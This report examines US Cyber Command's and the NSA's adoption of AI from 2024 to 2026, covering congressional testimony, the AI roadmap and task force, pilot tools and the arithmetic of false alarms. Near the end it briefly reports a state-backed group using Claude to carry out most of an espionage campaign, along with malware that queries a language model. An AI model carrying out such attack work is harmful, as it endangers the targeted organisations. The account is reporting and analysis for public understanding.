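# Gen. Timothy Haugh's 2025 congressional testimony and the case for AI in US cyber defense

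## What Haugh told Congress, and what his successor presented

General Timothy Haugh, a US Air Force officer, led both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA) until the Trump administration dismissed him in early April 2025. Cyber Command defends military networks and conducts operations in cyberspace. The NSA collects intelligence from foreign communications and electronic signals, and protects the US government's national security systems. The testimony on artificial intelligence (AI) often attributed to Haugh and dated 2025 comes from two speakers on several occasions. Haugh gave his statement to Congress on AI in April 2024. Lieutenant General William Hartman, the Army officer who became acting head of both organizations after Haugh's dismissal, gave the 2025 statement.

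Cyber Command dates from 2010 and has been a unified combatant command, the top tier of US military commands, since 2018. In his *Posture Statement of General Timothy D Haugh* (2024), Haugh listed four missions. The command defends the country against foreign hackers who threaten critical infrastructure and democratic processes, and it defends the Defense Department's worldwide information network, known as the DODIN. It also supplies cyber options for other commands' plans and works with allies and partners. The network matters to every other command because, as Haugh pointed out, all of their plans assume that leaders can send orders and data securely.

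The armed services supply the people who serve in the Cyber Mission Force. One part of Cyber Command, the Cyber National Mission Force, counters foreign hackers who threaten the country. Some of its teams go abroad on hunt forward missions, in which a partner country invites them to search its networks for intruders. Haugh reported 22 such deployments to 17 countries in 2023. The Cyber National Mission Force also houses the AI task force, which began work in 2024.

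One officer leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, an arrangement known as the dual hat. Hartman explained the reasoning to senators on 9 April 2025, at a hearing officially transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Cyber Command acts on intelligence about what an adversary is doing, but the action can expose the source of that intelligence. A single leader can weigh the value of the operation against the risk to the source and decide quickly. Breaking Defense's *Acting CYBERCOM chief says dual hat NSA role key to speed* (2025) reported this as a defense of keeping the arrangement.

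A year earlier, Haugh had defended the dual hat by citing a 2022 study, which concluded that separate leaders would make protecting national security more costly and less decisive. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence sponsored the study, so it was not an outside assessment. The arrangement has continued, and General Joshua Rudd held both posts when he testified in April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Wicker's *Chairman Wicker Leads SASC Hearing on U.S. Cyber Command* (2026).

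In a written posture statement each year, a military commander reports to Congress on threats and readiness and asks for what the command needs. The statement goes to the armed services committees, which draft the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Congress can also use the act to give orders. The act for fiscal year 2023 called for the AI roadmap, the five-year plan for adopting AI in military cyber operations.

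### Who said what, and when

| Date | Committee | Speaker | What was said on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2024 | Senate Armed Services | Haugh | Written statement on the AI roadmap, the command's existing use of AI, and Chinese and Russian plans |
| 25 March 2025 | Senate Intelligence | Haugh | One phrase, in an answer about CYBERCOM 2.0 |
| 26 March 2025 | House Intelligence | Haugh | Nothing |
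| Early April 2025 | None | None | The administration dismisses Haugh |
| 9 April 2025 | Senate Armed Services, cybersecurity subcommittee | Hartman | Written statement, opening remarks and several answers, including on the AI task force and large language models |
| 16 May 2025 | House Armed Services, cyber subcommittee | Hartman, with Pentagon official Laurie Buckhout | The announced subjects were cyberwarfare, cyber defense and the health of the Cyber Mission Force |

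Haugh is not known to have testified to either armed services committee in 2025, in open or closed session. The best evidence comes from Senator Mike Rounds, the Republican who chaired the 9 April hearing. Rounds said that threats had intensified since the subcommittee last met for an update from Cyber Command "a year ago", and that Haugh had testified "last year" on CYBERCOM 2.0, a plan to change how cyber forces are recruited, trained and equipped.

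In 2024 Haugh sat beside General Bryan Fenton, the head of Special Operations Command, according to the Office of Senator Cotton's *April 10 2024 Cotton questioning in Senate Armed Services Committee hearing* (2024). In 2025 the committee heard the two commands separately. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Hearing 119-75, Part 5* (2025) records that Fenton testified on 8 April, and Cyber Command's hearing was the next day. Haugh would presumably have been the witness if he had kept his post another week.

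A closed appearance is harder to rule out. LegiPlex's *Senate Cybersecurity Subcommittee Feb 25th, 2025* (2025) lists a closed briefing on Defense Department cyber operations for that day and names no witnesses. The listing is weak evidence, because its summary mostly describes a nomination for deputy secretary of defense. The commander also doesn't always attend closed cyber briefings. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive a briefing on Department of Defense cyber operations and readiness* shows that the witnesses at a later one were a Pentagon official and two brigadier generals.

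The 2024 statement is therefore Haugh's fullest known testimony on AI. Apart from the AI roadmap, he made two other points about AI in it. He said the command had already used forms of AI "for years" in various parts of its work, but did not specify which parts. He also projected that China and Russia would both use AI to develop autonomous cyber weapons, but gave no example of such a weapon in use.

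### The March 2025 hearings

Haugh's last known public testimony before his dismissal was at the intelligence committees' annual hearings on worldwide threats. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, read one statement for the panel, which also included the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Haugh spoke only when a member asked him a question.

Few did, because the hearings turned to a report The Atlantic had published the day before the Senate hearing. It revealed that senior officials had discussed imminent strikes on the Houthis in Yemen in a group chat that accidentally included the magazine's editor. The chat was on Signal, a commercial encrypted messaging app, and its members included Gabbard and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe. The morning after the Senate hearing, Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, complained that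 the affair had taken up most of the senators' time. It then dominated the House hearing as well.

Rev's *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 1*, a transcript of the Senate session, contains one substantial answer by Haugh on cyber defense. Senator Ted Budd asked about Volt Typhoon, the Chinese intrusion into US infrastructure, and what he could tell the power companies in North Carolina. Haugh replied that private companies control 99% of the country's critical infrastructure, so the government has to work through them. He said the intrusion came to light when companies noticed anomalous activity and asked the intelligence agencies for context. The agencies identified the threat and eventually who was behind it, and the companies and agencies had pursued the intruders together since then.

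Haugh repeated the 99% figure the next day, when Representative Ami Bera asked about Volt Typhoon and about Salt Typhoon, the Chinese compromise of US telecommunications companies. He gave no source for it either time. The exact number matters less than the argument it supported, which is that if nearly all of the infrastructure is privately owned, the first signs of an intrusion will usually appear on networks the government does not run. In both hearings, Haugh proposed partnership with industry as the remedy, and he did not present AI as part of it.

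Haugh mentioned AI only once, when Rounds asked him how critical CYBERCOM 2.0 was. He said his recommendation covered how the department manages, develops and equips its cyber talent, "underpinned by compute and AI". He did not say which AI systems he had in mind or what they would do.

The rest of Haugh's Senate answers were short. He told Budd that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given him clear guidance on an aggressive approach to restoring deterrence, and left the details for the closed session. He told Senator Todd Young that understanding China's investments in biotechnology was a growing priority. Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether foreign officials' private deliberations about military action would be a collection priority, and Haugh answered that the NSA's job was to warn of adversaries' plans and intentions. A text search for Haugh's name can miss this exchange because the transcript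 spells it "Hawk" in the question and labels him "Speaker 3" in the reply.

In the House, Rev's *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 2* shows Haugh answering five members and never mentioning AI. He promised Crawford that the NSA would cooperate with the committee's requests for documents. Three of the other exchanges concerned the chat:

- Joaquin Castro asked whether the NSA would classify a similar conversation if it intercepted one between Russian or Chinese officials. Haugh said that it would, to protect the way it had collected the information and not necessarily because of the content.
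- Jason Crow asked about an NSA warning on Signal. Haugh described it as advice on how to use encrypted apps, and agreed that Signal carried risks.
- Mike Quigley asked whether a Houthi commander would take warning from such messages. Haugh said yes, and added that the Houthis could detect approaching aircraft anyway.

Haugh's near silence on AI is weak evidence of his views, because no member asked him about it directly and both committees went on to closed sessions. Other witnesses did discuss AI, though their remarks are not evidence of what Haugh thought. Gabbard spoke of a boom in Chinese generative AI, and Ratcliffe described how the CIA uses AI to sort and summarize open-source material.

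### The dismissal

About a week later, Haugh and his deputy at the NSA were removed. The Record's *New US Cyber Command, NSA chief glides in first public appearance* reported bewilderment among lawmakers of both parties at the 9 April hearing. Rounds praised Haugh and said it was disappointing to lose such a leader "without strong justification". Democrats Jack Reed and Jacky Rosen were blunter, both calling the firing "sudden and inexplicable". Reed blamed a meeting with "a partisan conspiracy theorist", and Rosen cited press reports that the president had acted at the request of a private individual outside the government. Neither senator named the person.

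The administration has offered little to weigh against this account. Rosen said the administration had not consulted Congress, and she urged her colleagues to demand its reasons. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that day that much about the cause remained unknown.

Five weeks later, on 16 May, Hartman and Buckhout, who was performing the duties of assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, appeared before the House subcommittee, as DVIDS (2025), the military's media service, had announced. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Worried by CYBERCOM Firings, Lawmakers Dig Into Hiring Challenges* still called the firing unexplained. Roll Call's *Members vexed by Cyber Command turmoil* (2025) described "profound unease" among members of both parties about the firing and cuts at the NSA. The reports about an outside individual may be right, but the senators who repeated them offered no evidence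 of their own.

### Haugh's part in Hartman's statement

Hartman testified less than a week after the dismissal, and both Rounds and Rosen remarked on the short notice. His written testimony, the *Posture Statement of Lieutenant General William J. Hartman* (2025), is several thousand words long and covers threats, forces, budgets and technology. The command's staff had probably drafted much of it while Haugh was still in charge. Some passages closely follow Haugh's 2024 statement, but staff often reuse language from year to year, so the resemblance does not show that Haugh wrote or approved the 2025 text. No draft under his name is public, and Hartman's statement does not mention him.

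The political language in the text does not establish who drafted it either. The text includes references to "warrior ethos", border security, drug cartels and re-establishing deterrence, none of which featured in Haugh's 2024 statement. These could reflect the change of commander, but Haugh himself had told Budd on 25 March about Hegseth's guidance on restoring deterrence, so a final Haugh draft could well have used some of the same vocabulary.

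The evidence linking Haugh to the programs is stronger. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had produced the CYBERCOM 2.0 recommendation himself. The AI pilot projects that Hartman described on 9 April had run over the previous 12 months, almost entirely under Haugh's command. Hartman also contributed to this work as Haugh's deputy at Cyber Command.

Hartman alone gave the spoken answers, including a reply to Rounds about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese large language model. Large language models are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write, summarize and answer questions. Hartman said the DeepSeek model had alarmed the command and that Cyber Command had already put large language models into its hunt forward kits and offensive capabilities. Haugh said nothing similar in his 2024 statement or in either March hearing.

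Haugh's connection is even weaker to the written answers that Hartman later sent to Senator Tom Cotton, which cover AI assistants for cyber operators, among other subjects. The answers cite an FBI report dated 23 April 2025, so Hartman's office must have finished them at least two weeks after the hearing. Haugh had left before the hearing took place.

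## The AI roadmap and the AI task force

The U.S. Congress ordered an AI roadmap in *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1554* (2022), part of the annual defense authorization act that became law on 23 December 2022. It gave the head of Cyber Command and the Defense Department's chief information officer 270 days to produce a five-year plan for "rapidly adopting and acquiring" AI for the department's cyber forces. They had to coordinate with the NSA, the department's AI and research chiefs, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research.

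Congress listed 13 required elements for the plan, the last of them a catch-all. The first set the plan's scope. The plan had to rank possible uses of AI in protecting the department's systems and in "cyber effects operations", which disrupt, damage or manipulate an opponent's systems. It also had to address attacks on the military's own AI tools and attacks in which an adversary uses AI.

Most of the other elements would help Congress judge whether the plan was realistic and, later, whether the department was following it. It wanted an inventory of the AI already in use, a list of missing skills and technologies, and a division of responsibilities among the offices involved. Operators were to give feedback through wargames and experiments. The Defense Intelligence Agency was to help compare American and adversary work on AI in cyberspace. Congress also asked for a schedule with milestones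 and costs, and for interim and final measures of how far each activity had been adopted.

The 270-day deadline fell on 19 September 2023. Haugh later said the plan was completed in September 2023, so it was either on time or days late. The classified briefing to Congress seems to have been late. The act required it within 30 days of the plan's completion, but Senator Rounds placed it in early 2024, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript of 9 April 2025. Nobody at that hearing explained the gap.

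### What the public can see of the roadmap

Cyber Command appears to have published only summaries of the roadmap. In his April 2024 statement, Haugh divided the work into three areas: delivering AI for every kind of cyber mission, countering AI threats while exploiting new opportunities, and enabling adoption. He credited "more than a dozen partner organizations" with helping carry it out, but did not name them. DARPA, federally funded research centers and universities are likely candidates, since he thanked all of them that month for supporting the command's AI work.

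Michael Clark, the command's deputy director of plans and policy, gave a few more details in September 2024 at a conference hosted by the software company C3 AI. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM Unveils AI Roadmap for Cyber Operations* (2024), the roadmap contains over 100 activities in areas including security, national defense and contested logistics (moving supplies while an enemy tries to stop them). The first phase had more than 60 pilot projects and 26 new initiatives. The command did not list them, and it is unclear whether all of them count toward the 100 activities.

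The roadmap's schedule, costs, measures of adoption and comparison with adversaries are still not public. An outsider would need them to judge whether the roadmap is on track.

### The team that carries it out

The roadmap is a plan, and the AI task force is the team that Cyber Command set up to carry it out. A pilot is a test of one tool. Officials often mention all three together, which can make progress hard to judge, because some of the pilots in a plan for 60 may not have taken place, and a tool that did well in its pilot may not be in daily use.

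Haugh announced the task force in April 2024 at a Vanderbilt University conference, a week after discussing the roadmap with a House subcommittee. DefenseScoop's *Cybercom establishes AI task force* quoted him as saying he wanted the task force "to move us from opportunistic AI application to systematic adoption". He presumably meant that the command would decide where to apply AI, instead of teams adopting it whenever they found a useful tool. He said strategic and tactical objectives would drive those decisions.

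The task force's aims match the roadmap's three areas almost word for word. In a speech in Baltimore that June, Haugh explained the vaguest one, enabling adoption, as settling "non-material issues, like policies and standards" so that units could use AI securely and responsibly, Burgan reported for the trade publication MeriTalk. In July, Haugh said the team's work on threats included producing material on the weaknesses of large language models, how to secure them and how foreign states could target them, according to Breaking Defense.

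By then the task force was working inside the Cyber National Mission Force. Hartman told Rounds in 2025 that the command had a good plan "from a staff standpoint", but that it could add most value by getting AI into operations. The command therefore moved most of the task force's staff to the mission force and hired more AI specialists. Haugh gave a similar explanation in GovCIO Media's *Cybercom Task Force is Working to Mitigate Future AI Threats*: "We put it inside of our largest operational organization." Major General Lorna Mahlock, who led the mission force, could turn to the team whenever she had a hard problem.

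This makes sense for building tools, because the developers sit near the people who will use them and hear quickly when something doesn't work. It less obviously makes sense for setting policies and standards, because the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have their own cyber headquarters with their own problems and tools.

### How a pilot works

The task force's basic method is a 90-day pilot. Cyber Command has not published a manual for it, but Hartman's testimony and the budget documents described in DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget* outline the process. The mission force starts with an operational problem. The team then builds a tool or adapts a commercial one and tests it on the kind of task that operators perform. At the end, the command either scales the tool across the force or drops it, which Hartman said happens when a tool fails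 or doesn't meet a need.

The budget documents sort possible applications into five groups:

- security flaws and the means of exploiting them
- protecting networks, watching them and displaying what happens on them
- building models and making predictions
- personas and identities
- infrastructure and transport

They also assign testing to the command's Cyber Immersion Laboratory and mention third-party operational assessments. It is not clear whether every 90-day pilot gets an outside assessment.

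No public account describes a task force pilot in enough detail to follow it from start to finish. The nearest substitute is Panoptic Junction, a network-monitoring tool from Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of the cyber force. It went through similar stages, although nobody has described it as a 90-day pilot. Cyber Command adopted it to meet an October 2023 order in which President Biden told the Defense Department to try using AI to find and fix weaknesses in government systems.

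In early 2023 Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, then head of Army Cyber Command, asked for ways to automate tasks that were hard to get right. A team of Army specialists chose continuous monitoring, the constant checking of a system for weaknesses and suspicious activity. DefenseScoop's *DOD using Army tool to fulfill directive under AI executive order* reported that the project began before the public learned of Volt Typhoon in May 2023. The team later adjusted it to look for "living off the land," in which intruders use stolen credentials and a network's own tools to resemble ordinary users. The alternatives the team rejected are not public.

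Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, built the prototype with off-the-shelf AI. Barrett called the cost "very reasonable" but gave no figure. One set of AI functions reads threat intelligence and the records the department keeps when it approves a computer system for use, then works out which risks matter most for that system. A second set searches the system's event logs for signs of those risks. The public accounts do not identify the AI models.

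Several rounds of assessment began in April 2024, with the final prototype due in July, roughly 90 days later. One of the two main test scenarios imitated Volt Typhoon's behavior. The other scenario, the number of attacks in the tests and the number of false alarms have not been disclosed.

Barrett judged that the prototype worked. In DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot*, from November 2024, she said that every missed detection was either an unsuccessful attack or behavior that could be considered benign. This is a favorable reading by the head of the organization that developed the tool. Missing an unsuccessful attack still matters because the same intruder may try again. Cyber Command began a longer trial rather than putting the tool into general use, partly to improve usability and reduce false positives. In August 2025, FedTech (2025) was still describing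 an expansion into "a 12-month production pilot". The longer trial may have started late, or a second may have followed it.

In ninety days, testers can learn whether a tool runs on military networks, whether it can read the data there and whether operators find it worth the trouble. They can also stage attacks and count how many the tool catches. Learning how it performs against a real, patient intruder is much harder. No such intruder may be on the test network during those three months, and if one is there and the tool misses it, the testers may never find out. The government was still finding traces of Volt Typhoon more than a year after its exposure.

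A small test can also hide the problem of false alarms. If a tool raises ten a day on one network, a pilot team can check each by hand. On a hundred similar networks it would raise a thousand a day, and someone would have to be paid to check them. So a short pilot is a sensible and cheap way to discard weak ideas, but passing one is little evidence that a tool can be relied on across the whole Defense Department network.

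### Rounds's question about DeepSeek

In his opening remarks at the April 2025 hearing, Rounds said that competitive advantage would now be measured "in weeks and months, not years". DeepSeek-R1 had come out earlier that year, and he later asked Hartman what the command had done since its release to speed up the roadmap's capabilities and milestones, and what it needed to succeed.

Hartman answered mostly by describing work already under way: the roadmap, the move to the mission force, pilots that included tests on the Defense Department network, and Constellation, a joint effort with DARPA to turn research into working cyber tools. He also said that the command was pursuing long-term funding, but he did not name a milestone that it had brought forward. On staying ahead of China, he argued that the United States "builds the best software in the world" and that the government could draw on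 this by working with industry. That may well be true of software in general, but it does not address Rounds's point about how quickly the military adopts new software.

Senator Cotton asked more directly, in writing, whether the command had shifted its strategy and investments because of DeepSeek. Hartman's reply is classified. According to another written answer, AI copilots and agentic assistants, which can carry out a series of steps for an operator, were "not yet fielded". The command planned to begin deploying them in fiscal year 2026, which started six months after the hearing.

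### A chief AI officer

Later in 2025 the command created the position of chief AI officer at its headquarters. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the first to hold it, announced his appointment on LinkedIn that November (Jamison, 2025, *Reid Novotny Named Chief AI Officer at US Cyber Command*). He used AI to help write the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Cyber Command Taps Reid Novotny as New AI Chief*.

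In public, Novotny mainly emphasized flexibility. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), he said the command was building infrastructure that would let operators switch between models from different companies. He wanted it to work even if they asked for "an open-source made-in-China model". A year after Hartman had spoken of alarm at DeepSeek, the command's AI chief was prepared to use a Chinese model if it suited the job. Novotny said the command was testing different degrees of human oversight, but would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool".

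The task force continued alongside the new post. In his testimony for a hearing on 28 April 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) said that a general officer at headquarters was leading the command's AI work together with the task force in the Cyber National Mission Force, and that some of the work was still proceeding under the five-year roadmap. The command's fiscal year 2027 budget documents, described in Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026), propose similar AI task forces throughout Cyber Command to scale up pilots and make AI a routine part of missions.

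Other task forces, separate from the one Haugh set up, have since appeared. Around May 2026, Rudd announced a joint Cyber Command and NSA team to bring commercial AI models onto highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which cited Politico. Army Cyber Command had set up Task Force Lexington in April. DefenseScoop reported in August that the task force was creating AI agents for jobs such as data engineer and host analyst. By October, it had mapped out an entire cyber protection team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

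Ronzelle Green succeeded Novotny in September 2026. Green is a rear admiral in the Coast Guard Reserve and previously led research and development at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and maps. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, found that current and former officials were unsure where the command's AI work was centered. "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing," one command official said. Several sources wanted Green to bring the scattered projects together.

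That sounds a lot like the opportunistic use of AI that Haugh had set out to end more than two years earlier. The sources were anonymous and may have had their own views about who should be in charge, and some lack of coordination is natural when many units adopt a technology at once. Still, the complaint fits how the command organized the work. It put its AI team inside one operational unit, added a headquarters chief more than a year later, and then proposed more task forces elsewhere.

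Rudd's April 2026 testimony is the latest clear official evidence that the original task force and the roadmap were still in use under those names. Matishak's report on Green's appointment mentions neither. If the command keeps to the original five years, the roadmap will run until about September 2028.

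## AI in network defense and intelligence analysis

Much of the case for AI in network defense rests on the difficulty of detecting intruders who leave little malicious code behind. Antivirus software traditionally checks files for distinctive features, such as code fragments, that researchers have recorded from known malicious programs. Intruders who "live off the land" use a real password and the network's own tools, so the software has nothing to match.

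Daniel McCormack, chief operations officer of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said in AFCEA's *On Point* interview series that intruders seem to use malware only where they have to, and he called such intrusions "malware-lite." This limits the value of the malware samples that Cyber Command regularly helps make public. Haugh reported that hunt forward missions had led to the public release of more than 90 samples in 2023. Antivirus companies can use a sample to update their software to detect that malware, but an intruder who uses only the network's own tools may leave no sample to publish.

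In April 2025, Senator Rosen asked Hartman to explain living off the land in lay terms. He said that defenders have to detect the intruder's behavior. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, he added that the command knew how to do this and that AI "is going to help us".

### Learning what is normal

A behavioral detection system starts with records of ordinary activity: who logged in, from which machine, at what hour, and what they opened. It uses these records to build a profile of each account, often by comparing the account with those of people in similar jobs. It then scores each new event by how unlikely it is given that profile, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

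Suppose a supply clerk logs in from the same desk every weekday morning and uses three databases. One night the clerk's account logs in from a machine in another building, with the correct password, and connects to 40 servers. Antivirus software would not flag this because no malicious program ran, but a behavioral system would raise an alarm because the account has never done anything like it.

The method can miss intruders and raise false alarms. If an intruder was already on the network while the system was learning, its profile of normal activity includes the intruder's. This is a real possibility, since US agencies reported in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some networks for at least five years. A patient intruder can also stay close to an account's usual activity. Innocent people often do unusual things too, such as covering a colleague's night shift.

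A very large network produces a lot of unusual but harmless activity. In a hypothetical example, a million accounts each log in ten times a day, for a total of ten million logins. An intruder with one stolen account adds 20 more.

| Invented setting | Intruder's logins flagged | Innocent logins flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: flags 90% of the intruder's logins and 0.1% of innocent ones | 18 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 560 |
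| Strict: flags 50% of the intruder's logins and 0.001% of innocent ones | 10 | About 100 | 1 in 11 |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the sensitive setting would keep more than 100 people busy for a full working day, every day, at five minutes per alarm. The strict setting needs about one person, but it misses half of what the intruder does, and a more careful intruder might not set it off at all.

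The system can do better by looking for several alarms on the same account. In the sensitive setting, the stolen account sets off about 18 in a day. Innocent accounts can also collect several, because false alarms cluster on people whose activity can look a lot like an intruder's, such as a technician who spends a weekend moving servers. If false alarms fell at random, an innocent account somewhere on the network would collect three or more in a day only about once every eight days.

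Readers can learn little from the share of attacks a tool catches in a test unless the tester also gives the false-alarm rate and the size of the network. The false-alarm rate of Panoptic Junction, the Army's monitoring tool, is not public.

### What Hartman claimed for the pilots

Hartman told Senator Rounds that the previous year's AI pilots, run in 90-day rounds, had helped secure the Defense Department network at its edge, where it meets outside networks; on the devices that carry its traffic; and at its endpoints, the computers and other machines that people use. Records from the edge show connections in and out, network devices can show movement between internal machines, and endpoints show what someone did after logging in. Watching all three makes sense because an intruder who looks ordinary in one set of records may stand out when a system combines them.

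"It has been very successful," Hartman said. He did not say how many intrusions the tools had found or missed, how many false alarms they had raised, or whether they did better than the tools already in use. In his written statement, he said that the AI task force's pilots were "having operational impact today", but he gave no example.

Haugh did give figures on other subjects at the same hearing. He said agreements with infrastructure operators in Guam had reduced the threat to them by about 25%, and a special personnel system had cut the time it took to hire civilians by 45%. He didn't explain how the command had measured the threat in Guam, so the 25% figure is not strong evidence either. But it shows that he could offer a rough measure of success in an open hearing, and he offered none for AI.

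Secrecy could reasonably explain part of this, because a published detection rate would help intruders judge their chances. Hartman answered four of Senator Cotton's seven written questions on AI entirely in a classified annex and two partly there. The one he answered fully in public was about cybersecurity compliance tools, which the command was evaluating but had not made a focus of its AI spending. Senators with access to the annex know more than the public, but they may not have seen test results, because Cotton's questions did not cover how well the pilots had worked.

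Hartman's other defensive claim was about the large language models in the hunt forward kits, but he did not say what the models do there. They could summarize logs, translate documents or suggest where to look next, any of which would help a small team on an unfamiliar network. In a written answer, he said the command was working with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies, to put the hunt forward kit and the kit for the Defense Department network on a common platform. That could make it easier to share tools between them. He also gave no details of the command's offensive use of language models.

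A year later, the public evidence had barely changed. In April 2026, Rudd wrote that the command was investing in AI to improve threat detection, response times and predictive analysis, the same list Hartman had given. Rudd said that "many" of the pilots were having operational impacts, but he named no tool and gave no results.

A useful result would include a comparison with simpler methods. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in September 2025 that defenders need AI tools to handle AI-generated threats. But Defense One's *Fight AI-powered cyber attacks with AI tools, intelligence leaders say* (2025) reports that he also thought the Pentagon could use more "good old-fashioned automation". Some of the gains from an AI pilot might have come from such automation instead, and neither Hartman nor Rudd said anything in public that would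 help separate the two effects.

### AI in NSA analysis

Network defenders study activity on the systems they protect, while NSA analysts study what the agency has collected from foreign communications, and the volume of that material is much of the analysts' difficulty. Mistakes also have different consequences. An analyst loses a minute if an AI tool points to an irrelevant message, but a military unit might lose a system it needs if a defensive tool wrongly cuts off a machine.

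Most of Haugh's known comments about AI at the NSA date from the summer of 2024. That July he said that more than 7,000 analysts had started using generative AI tools in the past year, for intelligence, cybersecurity and office work. Defense One's *More than 7,000 NSA analysts are using generative AI tools, director says* (2024) also quoted him as saying that the agency had more than 170 AI projects. About ten were projects that "we gotta get right" because of their importance to national security, though he did not name them. The other 160 or so let people experiment, and he expected some to become just as important. The total is therefore a better indication of how widely the agency was trying AI than of how many working systems it had.

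In August 2024, Haugh said the tools speed analysts "to the right piece of information" and then give them ways to look for more (MeriTalk, 2024). Many of the tools used natural language processing, which lets computers work with human language. As evidence that the tools worked, he had said in July that feedback from the workforce was "overwhelmingly positive". This suggests that people find the tools convenient, but it doesn't show whether their reports became more accurate or whether they missed less.

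Haugh added little in 2025. His one remark on AI at the March hearings was about military cyber forces and not about NSA analysts.

By September 2026 the NSA was still mostly describing what it hoped AI would do. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the agency's cybersecurity chief said AI would let analysts do tasks that take them days or weeks "much faster". This prediction is more specific than Haugh's remarks because someone could later test it by timing the same tasks with and without AI.

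How much time analysts save will depend on how long they spend checking. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency will always need a human to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce and make sure it complies with the law, ExecutiveGov reported. In GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, Kosiba said the aim was to enhance analysts, not replace them. When a model flags a message about a planned attack, an analyst can easily check the result by reading the message. But if the model finds nothing of interest in a million messages, the analyst can't confirm that it didn't miss a warning without redoing much of the work.

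The legal check matters because some of the material includes Americans' communications. Rudd told senators in April 2026 that one of Cyber Command's primary sources of intelligence on cyber threats was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants. This also collects some messages to and from Americans. Faster searches of that material can also lead to faster violations of the rules. Haugh said in 2024 that the NSA had a governance process, under a chief responsible AI officer, to protect privacy and keep its use of AI lawful.

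The inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA evaluated how the NSA was integrating AI into its signals intelligence work and issued their findings in October 2022. In a March 2024 records request, the ACLU (2024) noted that the agencies had not released even a declassified version. The evaluation also predates the tools Haugh described.

In its technical journal, the NSA (2025) described a prototype, built with the Georgia Tech Research Institute, that uses large language models to process and add context to cyber threat information so that defenders can apply it quickly. The same issue included a method for detecting AI-generated text, which matters to analysts who need to know whether a person wrote a document.

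### What adversaries do with AI

Haugh projected in 2024 that China and Russia would both use AI to develop autonomous cyber weapons. Hartman's 2025 claim was much safer because it was only about what was possible. He wrote that there was "no inherent obstacle" to adversaries using AI for the same purposes as the United States, "or even more". By April 2026 Rudd was describing current use, writing that adversaries "employ AI for similar purposes as we do".

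The public evidence supports Hartman and Rudd. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The model's output sometimes included fabrications, such as login details that didn't work. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't easily check its account.

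The same month, Google's threat intelligence group reported that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had targeted Ukraine with malware that got some of its instructions from a language model while running. Google said this was the first time it had seen such malware in live operations.

Haugh's projection has held up less completely. Public evidence supports the direction he predicted, but not yet the autonomy. The Chinese campaign came close to autonomy in its individual steps, but people chose the targets and made the main decisions. The hackers also used an American company's commercial product, so the case does not show that China had developed a weapon of its own. The Russian malware used a language model for a narrow task. Better examples may be classified. Cotton asked Hartman whether adversaries had used AI-enabled cyber capabilities against US critical infrastructure,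 and the entire answer is in the annex.

The abilities of Claude Mythos Preview suggest that the remaining gap is closing. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026 because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave selected organizations access so they could secure their own software. That June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

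This is evidence about what AI can do, not about what China or Russia has. But seven months is a short lead. If the trend continued, other models would be expected to reach the same level by about the end of 2026. Defenders were already short of time before Mythos. Hartman wrote in 2025 that attackers exploited over 25% of vulnerabilities within 24 hours of disclosure. He cited an article about 159 flaws that attackers had exploited early that year, so the percentage presumably covers only exploited flaws, not all disclosed ones.

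On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned in a statement published by the NSA that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk". The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A US executive order that month required national security agencies to create classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. According to Defense One (2026), the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough for the order to cover. Developers of those models can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

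### Defense without a deterrent

Better detection may not help much if adversaries lose nothing by trying again. Senator Angus King made this argument to Hartman at the April 2025 hearing, saying, "You can't patch your way out of this." He was discussing US cyber policy in general, but the point applies to AI tools too. King said deterrence requires the capacity to retaliate, the will to do it, and an adversary who knows about both. He thought the United States had the capacity but apparently not the will, so attackers faced few consequences.

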